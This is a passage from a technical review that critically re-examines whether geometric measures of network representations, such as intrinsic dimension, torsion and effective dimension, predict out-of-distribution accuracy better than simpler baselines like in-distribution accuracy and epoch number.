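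Intrinsic dimension is at least quick to compute. For the largest model they timed, Mordacq and colleagues computed it in 13 minutes, while training a probe took more than five hours.

### Training data and scale

Neither survey controls for the models' training images. Three vision transformers of almost the same size, about 86 million parameters each, show how much this can matter. Arputharaj and colleagues list the training data for these models, and Mordacq and colleagues report the probe accuracies. The last column gives accuracy on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of plant, animal and fungus photographs.

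| Model | Training images | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.3 million | 77.8% | 49.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 83.8% | 68.3% |
| DINOv3 | 1,689 million | 84.5% | 70.6% |

From the first model to the third, accuracy on iNaturalist rises by about 21 percentage points, while model size barely changes. The training methods also changed, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from data. But controlling for the number of parameters would remove none of the difference. If training on more varied images both lowers intrinsic dimension and improves accuracy, the two will correlate even if intrinsic dimension has no effect on accuracy.

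The kind of data matters too. The ResNet-50s from Barlow Twins and CLIP, for example, were trained on very different images: ImageNet without labels for Barlow Twins, and 400 million captioned images from the web for CLIP.

| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | SUN397 (scenes) | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 72.9% | 71.6% | 38.1% |
| CLIP | 69.6% | 76.5% | 13.7% |

CLIP is better than the other model at recognising scenes and far worse at recognising species, so no measure computed once on ImageNet can rank the two models correctly for both tasks. Mordacq and colleagues find that models trained on captions, such as CLIP, depart most visibly from the general relationship between intrinsic dimension and accuracy. They suggest that matching images to text confines the representations to a narrow cone.

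Training on web-scale data also blurs the meaning of new-class shift. A collection of 1,689 million web images must contain many flowers, meals and aircraft, even if nobody labelled them, so a probe for flower species tests how well the model organised things it has seen rather than how it handles unfamiliar ones. Chou and colleagues separated seen from unseen classes much more cleanly by going from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100.

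Repeating the analysis on models trained only on ImageNet would partly address the problem, because the training images would be the same, though the training methods would still differ. Other researchers could do this because Arputharaj and colleagues name the training data for each model.

### Depth predicts accuracy about as well as compression

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, analysed 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families, with accuracies from 58.1% to 85.8%. The study uses the participation ratio of all the representations together, without separating the classes. Its main measure is *total compression*:

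C = log(participation ratio at the last layer / participation ratio at the first layer)

A network that goes from 100 dimensions to 10 has C = log(0.1) ≈ −2.3. More negative values mean more compression. The table gives Pearson's r with ImageNet accuracy.

| Predictor | Correlation | Given number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Total compression, C | −0.65 | −0.71 |
| Participation ratio at the last layer | +0.50 | +0.67 |
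| Number of layers | +0.64 | +0.61 |

Yadav concludes that geometry predicts accuracy beyond what model size explains. But the number of layers, which is not a geometric measure, predicts accuracy almost as well as compression does (correlations of 0.64 and 0.65 in magnitude). With 52 independent models, the 95% interval for compression would run from 0.46 to 0.78, so this difference is too small to be meaningful.

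Compression could still help predict accuracy beyond what depth already predicts. That depends on how strongly compression and depth correlate, which the study doesn't report. The partial correlation between compression and accuracy, controlling for depth, would be −0.50 if compression and depth correlated at −0.5, but only −0.30 if they correlated at −0.8.

The number of parameters is a particularly poor control here. The four VGG models are among the largest, with 133 to 144 million parameters, but reach only 69% to 74% accuracy. EfficientNets reach 78% to 84% with 5 to 66 million. VGG dates from 2014 and EfficientNet from 2019, and architectures and training methods improved in between. The age of a design may play the same role in this survey as the epoch number does in a single training run, because newer networks differ from older ones in many ways and are also more accurate.

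A higher participation ratio at the last layer goes with better accuracy, but it also raises the compression measure C, which goes with worse accuracy. The correlation between C and accuracy must therefore come largely from the first layer, where accurate networks have a higher participation ratio. The first layer's geometry depends heavily on design choices such as how the network divides up the image, so C may reflect the first-layer design of a family of networks more than how those networks process information.

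Yadav also reports a version of the test with CIFAR-10 images, finds similar correlations, and presents them as evidence that the relationship holds under transfer. The paper doesn't explain how networks with 1,000 ImageNet outputs were scored on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so it is hard to say whether this result concerns OOD accuracy. The analysis of 15 text-generating models doesn't use any measure of accuracy. Yadav finds a correlation of 0.69 between compression and "representation quality", but defines quality as the participation ratio at the last layer, which is also part of the formula for compression.

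### Two versions of the same network

The PyTorch software library offers two sets of trained weights for many of its image networks. The second set, v2, always has higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues used 20 such pairs to test whether geometric measures could predict which set does better on new tasks. Both networks in a pair have the same architecture and size, which removes two of the main confounders.

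They measured GLUE effective dimension and utility on ImageNet, using 50 images from each of two randomly chosen classes, and repeated this 100 times. They predicted that a version would have the better linear probe if it was higher on both measures by more than the combined standard errors, and otherwise made no prediction. They then trained linear probes on nine image datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

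The measures favoured v1 for 13 architectures and v2 for one, and were inconclusive for the other six. The 14 conclusive results yielded 126 predictions, of which 92 (73%) were correct. Chou and colleagues compare this with a 37.22% success rate for choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy.

The two percentages appear to cover different sets of models. No whole number out of 126 gives 37.22%, but 67 out of 180 does, and 180 is the number of comparisons for all 20 architectures. The published accuracies allow a comparison on the same 126 cases:

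| Rule | Correct predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension and utility | 92 | 73% |
| Always choose v1 | 85 | 67% |
| Always choose v2 (higher ImageNet accuracy) | 40 | 32% |

One case is a tie, so the last two rows add up to 125. On the same cases, ImageNet accuracy does even worse than the paper reports. But the rule "always choose v1", which uses no geometry, comes within seven correct predictions of the two measures. The whole difference comes from the Wide ResNet architecture, where the measures correctly favoured v2 on eight of the nine collections.

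The training recipe may be a confounder, like weight decay in the sweep. The v2 recipes often add stronger image augmentation or regularisation such as label smoothing, which trains the network on slightly softened labels. The geometric measures may therefore only reflect which recipe was used, and the version number already gives that information.

The results for the six architectures without a verdict are some evidence that geometry is more informative than this. If the 37.22% covers all 20 architectures, v2 was better in 67 − 40 = 27 of the 54 comparisons for these six.

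| Verdict from geometry | Architectures | Comparisons where v1 did better |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | 13 | 84 of 117 (72%) |
| None | 6 | at most 27 of 54 (50%) |
| v2 | 1 | 1 of 9 (11%) |

Where the measures found no clear difference, neither version had an advantage, which the version number alone would not predict. This supports the measures more strongly than the comparison with ImageNet accuracy does, but it rests on few architectures. Eight of the 14 architectures where the measures did find a clear difference belong to one family, RegNet, and these eight account for 58 of the 92 correct predictions. For the other six, the measures were right in 34 of 54 cases, or 63%.

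The measures did worst on the three vision transformers, with 12 correct predictions out of 27. One of these transformers has the largest gap in effective dimension in the test, 9.56 against 6.49, but the measures were right on only four of its nine collections. Both versions of each transformer start from a network pretrained on a huge set of Instagram images. In v1, only a linear classifier was fitted to ImageNet, whereas in v2 the whole network continued training on it. Unlike the other pairs, these therefore compare amounts of fine-tuning rather than two recipes for training from scratch.

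The measures' success also depends on the new task. They predicted the better version for all 14 architectures on food and 13 on flowers, but only 7 on scenes and 4 on pets. On pets, v2 was better for 11 of the 14 architectures, so ImageNet accuracy predicted the better version well. ImageNet contains over a hundred dog breeds, so pet breeds are hardly new classes for these networks. Similarly, in the CIFAR-10 sweep, in-distribution accuracy predicted performance well when the classes stayed the same.

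For one RegNet, changing from v1 to v2 raises ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowers accuracy on aircraft from 40.4% to 23.0%, so choosing a model by ImageNet accuracy alone can be a mistake. It remains uncertain how much effective dimension and utility add to knowing the recipe. Answering that would take more pairs like Wide ResNet, where the version number and the geometry lead to different predictions.

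Other measures did about as well, so the test gives no particular reason to prefer the GLUE measures. Chou and colleagues tried NC1, numerical rank, the participation ratio and the average distance within classes, alone and in pairs, and the success rates ranged from 62% to 76%.

### Comparisons of five models

Hazratian and colleagues add two much smaller comparisons. One covers five public ConvNeXt models and their accuracy on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet. The other covers five language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs from MNLI. The researchers tested these models on HANS, a set of pairs that models relying on shallow cues, such as shared words, tend to get wrong.

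Across the five ConvNeXt models, torsion has a Spearman rank correlation of +0.90 with accuracy, but five models are too few for this to be significant. If torsion were unrelated to accuracy, all 120 possible rankings of the models by torsion would be equally likely, and 10 of them give a correlation at least this strong in either direction. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 10/120, or 0.083.

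Statistical software often uses an approximation meant for larger samples, which gives a p-value of 0.037 here and makes the result look significant. Trying several measures also makes a chance finding more likely. With five unrelated measures, the probability that at least one reaches a correlation of 0.90 in either direction is about 35%.

The sign is also a problem, because it is the opposite of the one that Hazratian and colleagues expect and that they found for ResNet-18. TopoGeoScore can't adapt to this because its weights cannot be negative. Public ConvNeXt models also vary widely in size. The four in Yadav's survey range from 29 to 198 million parameters, so any quantity that grows with size could put a handful of such models in nearly the right order.

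The random seed is another source of noise in the language comparison. Accuracy on some HANS sentences can vary enormously with the seed alone, as it did among McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT, so retraining the same five models with new seeds could easily change their ranking. A convincing test would need several copies of each model, trained with different seeds, to compare the variation between models with the variation between copies.

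### Low intrinsic dimension and high effective dimension

The surveys seem to disagree about dimension, but much of the disagreement comes from using the word in different senses. Arputharaj et al. and Mordacq et al. report that lower dimension is better, while Chou et al. and, for images, Yadav report that higher is better.

Representations can have a low intrinsic dimension and a high RankMe or participation ratio, as in the earlier example of the closed curve in 20 dimensions. Mordacq and colleagues found that, within one set of models, accuracy was higher in models with lower intrinsic dimension and in models with higher RankMe. They also followed one DINO training run, in which intrinsic dimension fell while RankMe and accuracy rose. They interpret these results to mean that a good network compresses its input to a few degrees of freedom but spreads the result over many directions. They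 suggest that the gap between the two measures reflects how strongly the representations curve, since the two agree for a flat sheet.

This reconciles the signs, but it doesn't establish that both properties matter. In the DINO run, both changed along with accuracy, so training progress could explain all three changes. Mordacq and colleagues don't report whether RankMe still predicts accuracy among those of the 33 models with similar intrinsic dimension.

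The choice of points also matters. Chou and colleagues measure variation *within* classes, whereas Yadav pools all the classes, so Yadav's participation ratio also counts the directions that separate the classes. Under complete neural collapse, with K equally common classes that are equally far apart, the pooled participation ratio is K − 1, which is 999 for ImageNet and 1 for a two-class task.

This could explain why the correlation between accuracy and the participation ratio at the last layer changed sign in Yadav's results. It was positive for image models but −0.96 for eight language models trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. The most accurate language model had a participation ratio of 1.27, close to the 1 expected for two collapsed classes, and the least accurate had 4.43. On a task with three classes, where collapse would give 2, the best of four models had 1.89 and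 the worst 5.21. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, collapse would give 9. Among eleven networks trained on it, the ratio rose towards 9 with accuracy, from 1.9 for the least accurate to 4.2 for the most accurate.

The explanation is at best partial, because three other CIFAR-10 networks in the same paper have values between 9.2 and 10.0 but are only 86% to 88% accurate. Even so, a rule such as "prefer higher effective dimension" can't be carried over from a task with a thousand classes to one with two.

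## What geometry adds to simpler predictors

Which simple predictors a geometric measure has to beat depends on the data available.

| Predictor | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Epoch number | None |
| Feature norm, average confidence | Familiar images |
| RankMe, intrinsic dimension | Familiar images |
| In-distribution accuracy | Familiar images with labels |
| Torsion, curvature, GLUE measures | Familiar images with labels |
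| Thresholded confidence | Familiar images with labels, shifted images without labels |
| Agreement on the line | The same, and at least three networks |

Torsion and the GLUE measures use labels to sort images into classes, and the same labels can be used to compute in-distribution accuracy with almost no extra computation. RankMe and intrinsic dimension need no labels. When labels are unavailable, the fair comparison for these two measures is with the epoch number, the feature norm and *confidence*, which is the probability that a network assigns to the class it chooses.

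### Accuracy on the line

In-distribution accuracy is often very hard to beat. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models on familiar and shifted data, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. For many shifts, the models fall almost exactly on one line:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the *probit* transformation, which turns a percentage into the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where gaining one percentage point can halve the number of errors. The table gives R², the share of the variance in transformed OOD accuracy that the line explains.

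| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 (re-collected) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |

When Miller and colleagues evaluated networks after every epoch, the checkpoints fell on the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy as the finished models. The R² on CIFAR-10.2 was 0.99, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.995. In the single-run study, torsion's rank correlation with accuracy on the very similar CIFAR-10.1 was −0.913. Pearson and rank correlations aren't directly comparable, but in-distribution accuracy would probably have been a better predictor than torsion if the study had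 included it.

### Where the line breaks

Geometric measures can add more where in-distribution accuracy is a poor predictor of out-of-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues' clearest example is Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images, where the out-of-distribution images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one.

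Gaussian noise also disrupts the linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud and the classifier is linear. In this model, the relation holds if the shift enlarges the clouds by the same factor in every direction. Ordinary Gaussian noise instead adds the same amount of variance in every direction, so the proportional increase is largest where the images varied least. To test this explanation, they added noise with the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

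The line can also bend or slope downwards:

- **Spurious cues can bend it.** *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes an experiment on telling air from land, where whether the picture showed an animal or a vehicle was a misleading cue. The researchers kept the number of training images at 10,000 and strengthened the link between the cue and the label. The stronger the link, the more curved the relationship between the two accuracies.
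- **Wrong labels can reverse it.** *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports tests on coloured digits and satellite images whose training data combined a spurious cue with wrong labels. With few wrong labels the two accuracies rose together, but with many, models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. On the satellite images, the positive relationship survived when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.
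- **Reversals occur in real data.** Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found them in several datasets. They point out that a study that selects models by in-distribution accuracy will then miss the best ones, and may never notice that the reversal exists.

The experiment with wrong labels is especially relevant to choosing checkpoints, because the relationship could change from positive to negative within a single run as the network begins to memorise its training labels. A geometric measure that detected this change using familiar data would be very useful. The single-run studies of torsion don't test whether torsion can do this, since they use CIFAR-10 with its ordinary labels.

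### Effective robustness

To find out whether a network is more robust than its ordinary accuracy would suggest, researchers subtract the accuracy that the line predicts. The difference is its *effective robustness*:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b)

where Φ turns the transformed value back into a percentage. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, give a = 0.842 and b = −0.216 for CIFAR-10.1. The ResNet-18 from the single-run studies scored 95.3% on the ordinary test set. Its transformed accuracy is 1.675, so the line predicts 0.842 × 1.675 − 0.216 ≈ 1.194, or 88.4%. It actually scored 89.75%. The table adds two invented networks.

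| Network | In-distribution accuracy | Predicted on CIFAR-10.1 | Actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, last checkpoint | 95.3% | 88.4% | 89.75% | +1.4 points |
| Invented network A | 95.0% | 87.9% | 88.0% | +0.1 points |
| Invented network B | 93.0% | 84.8% | 86.0% | +1.2 points |

The ResNet-18's 1.4 points are not clearly different from zero, because the 95% margin is about 1.3 points even with all 2,000 test images. Network B has more effective robustness than network A, but A is the better choice for CIFAR-10.1 because it classifies more images correctly. Effective robustness helps explain why a measure predicts accuracy, but an engineer choosing a network wants the accuracy.

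Very few networks have much effective robustness, which is accuracy under distribution shift beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that most methods designed to improve robustness gave no effective robustness on re-collected test sets and similar shifts. Among models with more than 76% ImageNet accuracy, the main exceptions had trained on far more data, though extra data did not always produce effective robustness.

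Some studies instead use the ratio of OOD to in-distribution accuracy, or the gap between them. Neither controls for in-distribution accuracy. These invented networks lie exactly on the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10.1, so their effective robustness is zero:

| In-distribution accuracy | OOD accuracy | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 71% | 0.83 | 14 points |
| 90% | 79% | 0.88 | 11 points |
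| 95% | 88% | 0.92 | 7 points |

Any measure that tracks in-distribution accuracy will therefore correlate with both the ratio and the gap. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026), the ratio had a correlation of +0.978 with the epoch at which training stopped, across 15 small vision transformers that learned to copy another network's attention maps. The relationship became negative when the residual from a fitted line was used instead of the ratio.

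Hazratian and colleagues use the gap for their five language models, where many measures correlate with it at about −0.9. They conclude that the measures capture robustness rather than raw accuracy. But they also report that many of the measures correlate strongly with in-distribution accuracy, so the correlations with the gap can't show which of the two the measures capture. The same problem affects their five ConvNeXt models, where torsion correlates at +0.90 with accuracy on both corrupted and ordinary images.

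Partial correlation can also be used to control for in-distribution accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually increasing changes to images, reports that larger models in one family of vision transformers did better under shift. With in-distribution accuracy controlled for, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358, so the larger models' advantage came from their higher in-distribution accuracy. Researchers could do the same calculation for CIFAR-10 in the torsion studies.

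### Models with different training data

Effective robustness needs a correction when models were trained on different data, as most public models were. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Each group looked more robust when in-distribution accuracy was measured on the other group's test set. A model tends to score poorly on a test set that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts too low an out-of-distribution accuracy and the model's effective robustness comes out too high.

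Their solution is to control for both accuracies at once, which replaces the line with a plane:

logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = w₁ · logit(accuracy on test set 1) + w₂ · logit(accuracy on test set 2) + b

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which has much the same effect as the probit. To fit the plane, they also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets. For ImageNet and LAION, a collection of captioned web images, the change was dramatic. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982. The LAION models' average effective robustness over four shifts fell from 5.96 points to zero.

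Some differences remained for models not used in the fit. Publicly released LAION models were 39.8 points above the line on ImageNet-R and still 7.5 points above the plane. The method also requires knowing what data each model was trained on, which is often impossible for commercial models.

This matters for anyone who tests geometric measures on public models. If web-scale training data leaves a recognisable geometric pattern, a measure that detects the pattern will predict effective robustness relative to ImageNet alone, because it identifies the training data. Most of that apparent success should disappear once the second test set is included.

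### Using unlabelled shifted images

Once some shifted images are available, even without labels, an engineer can estimate accuracy on them directly. *Average thresholded confidence*, from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, has two steps:

1. On labelled familiar images, find the confidence threshold for which the share of images below it equals the network's error rate.
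2. On the shifted images, count the share above the threshold. That share is the predicted accuracy.

Suppose a network gets 900 of 1,000 familiar images right. The threshold is then the confidence that 100 of those images fall below, say 0.7. If 22% of the shifted images fall below 0.7, the predicted accuracy is 78%. Garg and colleagues usually got better results when they scored confidence by *negative entropy*, which uses the probabilities of all the classes.

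The table gives the average prediction error in percentage points. The simpler method, in the middle column, uses the network's average confidence as the predicted accuracy. The classes in Living-17 are broad groups of living things, and the last row gives the error on kinds that were absent from training.

| Shift | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, re-collected | 6.9 | 2.9 |
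| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |

Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every shift. Suppose the shifted data contain more images that look like cats. There may be more cats, or just more dogs that look like cats. The unlabelled images can be identical in both cases even though the network's accuracy differs.

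*Agreement on the line* uses several networks. Baek and colleagues measure how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels, and find that agreement follows nearly the same line as accuracy. The simplest version of the method works like this:

1. For every pair of networks, measure agreement on familiar images and on shifted images.
2. Apply the probit transformation and fit a line to the pairs.
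3. Use the line's slope and intercept to convert each network's in-distribution accuracy into a predicted OOD accuracy.

For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205, close to the accuracy line's 0.842 and −0.216. For the ResNet-18 above, it predicts 89.1%, and the actual accuracy is 89.75%. The agreement line also shows when in-distribution accuracy is an unreliable predictor. On Camelyon17, the accuracy line has an R² of only 0.263 and the agreement line has 0.226, so an engineer could see the problem without labels.

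However, this simple version can't improve the choice of checkpoint, because it ranks the checkpoints exactly as in-distribution accuracy does as long as the slope is positive. A second version also uses each pair's agreement on the shifted images, so it can change the order. Baek and colleagues applied it to checkpoints saved every five epochs from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for CIFAR-10.1 were off by 2.19 points on average. The setting is almost the same as in the torsion studies, and the method needs only one training run.

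Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that lightly fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model often agree too much on shifted data, because they start from the same weights and barely move. Only giving each copy a different random starting point for its final layer reliably fixed this. For classifiers trained on CLIP's frozen representations, the average error in predicted accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was then 14.6% of the true accuracy, compared with 37.0% when only the order of the training data differed.

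It would be unfair to expect torsion or effective dimension to match these methods, which use shifted images. Baek and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.995 between predicted and true accuracy for one network across all the corruptions and severities in CIFAR-10-C. A measure computed only from source data has the same value for every shift, so it could not show any correlation in that test. An engineer can use such a measure before any shifted images exist, but has little reason to ignore those images once they are available.

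### Measuring the added value

The most direct test of whether a geometric measure adds information is to fit one regression that predicts OOD accuracy from in-distribution accuracy and another that also uses the geometric measure, then compare their R² on networks not used to fit either one. Separate networks are necessary because adding a variable to a regression, even random numbers, never lowers R² on the data used to fit it.

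Hazratian and colleagues report gains in R² from adding a third geometric measure to a model that already contains torsion and curvature, which doesn't test whether geometry improves on simpler predictors. They compute R² on the same checkpoints they used to fit the model. With 21 independent checkpoints, a predictor made of random numbers would explain about one-eighteenth of the remaining variance on average, and the best of many such predictors would explain much more.

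How much a geometric measure can add depends on the shift. If in-distribution accuracy already has an R² of 0.99, it can add at most 0.01, while on Camelyon17 it could add more than 0.7. Even a tiny gain can matter. Across the 148 models that Shi and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.1, the single line had an R² of 0.996 but was still off by 1.07 points on average. The best few checkpoints of a run may differ by less than that, so it makes sense to compute R² only among checkpoints that someone might deploy.

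Researchers can also correlate the measure with effective robustness. Two things limit how strong that correlation can be:

- **Noise in the test set.** At 90% accuracy on 2,000 images, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 0.67 points. If effective robustness appears to vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, about 45% of its variance is noise, and even a perfect measure would reach a correlation of only about 0.74.
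- **Overlap with in-distribution accuracy.** If the measure correlates with in-distribution accuracy at 0.9, its correlation with the residual can't exceed √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44. Removing the effect of in-distribution accuracy from the measure as well, as partial correlation does, avoids this.

A straight line also has to fit the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. If the true relationship is curved, the residuals from the line vary with in-distribution accuracy, and a measure that only tracks in-distribution accuracy will seem to predict them.

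A measure should then predict accuracy for architectures and shifts that were not used to fit it. For example, Garg and colleagues tuned a method based on the drop in confidence between familiar and shifted images, using labelled shifts in Living-17 that involved only familiar kinds of living thing. On new kinds, tuning cut the method's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but thresholded confidence had an error of 10.2 points without any tuning on shifted data. For torsion, a rule fitted to the ResNet-18 checkpoints would rank the five ConvNeXt models in almost reverse order, because the correlation changes sign.

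### Good rankings and good choices

The last test is the selection gap, which can rank scores very differently than correlation does. A score that orders 21 checkpoints perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first, still has a Spearman correlation of 0.73, but an engineer who trusts it deploys the worst checkpoint. A score that puts the best checkpoint first and orders the other 20 at random has a selection gap of zero, even though its average correlation is only 0.14.

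TopoGeoScore's ablation, in which Hazratian and colleagues removed one part of the training objective at a time, appears to contain a real example:

| Version of the score | Correlation | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full | −0.641 | 0 |
| Without the invariance term | −0.645 | 22 points |
| Without the rule against negative weights | −0.571 | 0 |

Removing the invariance term strengthens the correlation very slightly but widens the gap from 0 to 22 points. Allowing negative weights weakens the correlation without creating a gap. Hazratian and colleagues rightly conclude that correlation alone can mislead. But the 22-point gap probably reflects harsher corruption rather than a worse network, so researchers should compute the gap separately for each shift.

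At severity 5 alone, the correlations for torsion, TopoGeoScore and a fixed-weight version of TopoGeoScore range from −0.905 to −0.834, but all three select checkpoints with the same accuracy.

*Ranking Neural Checkpoints* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2020) reports both correlations and selection results for a related problem, choosing which pretrained network to fine-tune on a new task with labels. It gives the share of tasks for which the best network is a measure's first choice or among its top three. Considering the top three is realistic when an engineer can test a few candidates. The paper also divides the best accuracy among a measure's top few networks by the best accuracy overall, so a measure loses little for picking a network that is almost as accurate as the best. The same ratio for curvature's choice on CIFAR-10.1 is 71.25 / 89.75 ≈ 0.79.

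A selection gap also needs a default for comparison, since keeping the last checkpoint matched torsion's gap of zero on CIFAR-10.1.

### Which studies made these comparisons

The studies of geometry and shift differ a good deal in which simple predictors they include:

| Study | Compared with or controlled for in-distribution accuracy? | Compared with or controlled for epoch? | Tested selection? |
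|---|---|---|---|
| Hazratian and Zia, ResNet-18 | No | Only random or early checkpoints | Yes |
| Hazratian and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | No | No | Yes |
| Hazratian and colleagues, OGBN-Arxiv | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chou and colleagues, CIFAR-10 sweep | Yes | Same for every network | No |
| Chou and colleagues, pairs of public models | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |

Hazratian and Zia also included the feature norm, which did slightly better than torsion. Neither group reports a gain in held-out R² over in-distribution accuracy or a correlation with effective robustness.

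For the sweep by Chou and colleagues, the published correlations give the minimum that effective dimension adds to test accuracy as a predictor on the networks in the sample. Two predictors together explain at least as much variance as the better one alone, so adding effective dimension raises R² by at least its squared correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy minus that of test accuracy.

| Networks | R² from test accuracy | R² from effective dimension | Minimum gain |
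|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SGD | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| MobileNet, SGD | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| VGG-19, SGD | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0 |

These gains on new classes are the best evidence that geometry can predict out-of-distribution accuracy better than in-distribution accuracy does. Effective dimension has a larger advantage if the engineer doesn't know whether test accuracy correlates positively or negatively with out-of-distribution accuracy in a given sweep. On corrupted images in the same sweep, however, in-distribution accuracy was the best predictor.

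For the public models, the two GLUE measures did far better than ImageNet accuracy but only slightly better than the rule "always choose v1". In Yang and Park's small language-style networks, the pretraining loss, which developers record anyway, predicted OOD accuracy better than any geometric summary did.

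## Controls and interventions

All the correlations so far compare networks without altering them. In a *control*, researchers scramble the data that go into the measure and leave the network unchanged, which shows what the measure responds to. To find out whether changing the geometry changes accuracy, they need an *intervention*, in which they change the network or its representations and test its accuracy again.

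### Scrambling the data

Hazratian and Zia recomputed their measures on altered data and correlated them with the same out-of-distribution accuracies as before.

| Control | What it changes | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Label shuffling | Which images count as a class | The whole cloud of points |
| Feature shuffling | Which feature values occur together | Roughly, the simple statistics of the features |
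| Rewiring | Which images have links between them | The number of links per image |
| Rotation | The directions of the axes | Every distance between points |

They report that the correlations for torsion and curvature "collapse or invert" under the first three controls and largely persist under rotation. They conclude that the measures depend on how neighbourhoods line up with the classes, not on trivial properties of the graphs.

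That would be a fair conclusion about what the measures respond to, but it doesn't rule out training progress as an explanation, because training changes neighbourhoods too. For example, suppose a much simpler measure, the share of images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class, rises from 40% at the first checkpoint to 95% at the last. With ten equally common classes, label shuffling brings it to about 10% at every checkpoint, so its correlation with accuracy disappears. Feature shuffling has much the same effect, and rotation has none. The measure would therefore pass all three controls, even though it is only the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on in-distribution data.

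Rotating the representations hardly tests these measures, because they depend only on distances, which rotation preserves. Replacing out-of-distribution accuracy with another outcome, rather than changing the data, might be more informative. For example, if the learning rate falls throughout a run, the correlation between learning rate and torsion would show how strong a correlation can get when robustness is not involved.

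### Two accounts of label shuffling

Hazratian and Zia predict that shuffling either labels or features should drive the correlations towards zero, and they call this prediction "falsifiable". In the later paper, Hazratian and colleagues report that correlations "largely persist under label shuffling" and collapse only under feature shuffling and rewiring. The label-shuffling result counts against the proposed mechanism by the earlier paper's standard.

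Both accounts could be accurate, because the later result covers only the eight measures with the strongest correlations, which may not include both torsion and curvature. But the papers probably share a training run, so the difference needs an explanation.

Correlations might survive because a measure computed on the graph would track how well the network separates the classes. A random sample of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten from each class. If the network has separated the classes, most of an image's nearest neighbours still come from its own class, so the graph breaks up into about ten clusters, which tighten as training continues. The measure would therefore probably track in-distribution accuracy.

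The collapse in correlation under rewiring is also weaker evidence than it seems. Hazratian and colleagues note that several measures become degenerate or undefined on fully rewired graphs, which leaves no usable values to correlate with accuracy.

They also check how much each kind of scrambling changes TopoGeoScore, where higher is worse. On average, label shuffling raises it by 0.63 and feature shuffling by 2.03, while rotation leaves it unchanged. However, they trained the score's weights to produce this pattern, with a target rise of 0.5 under shuffling, so the check mainly shows that the training worked. A shift in the score also doesn't imply a loss of correlation. If label shuffling added exactly 0.63 to every checkpoint's score, the checkpoints' ranking would stay the same.

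### Adding noise to representations

Yadav goes further and claims "bidirectional causality" between geometry and accuracy. The experiment used three networks trained on CIFAR-10. Yadav added random noise to their penultimate-layer representations and measured the participation ratio and the in-distribution accuracy. These are the results at the highest noise level:

| Network | Participation ratio without noise | With noise | Change in accuracy |
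|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9.8 | 228.8 | −1.5 points |
| ResNet-34 | 9.2 | 225.8 | −1.7 points |
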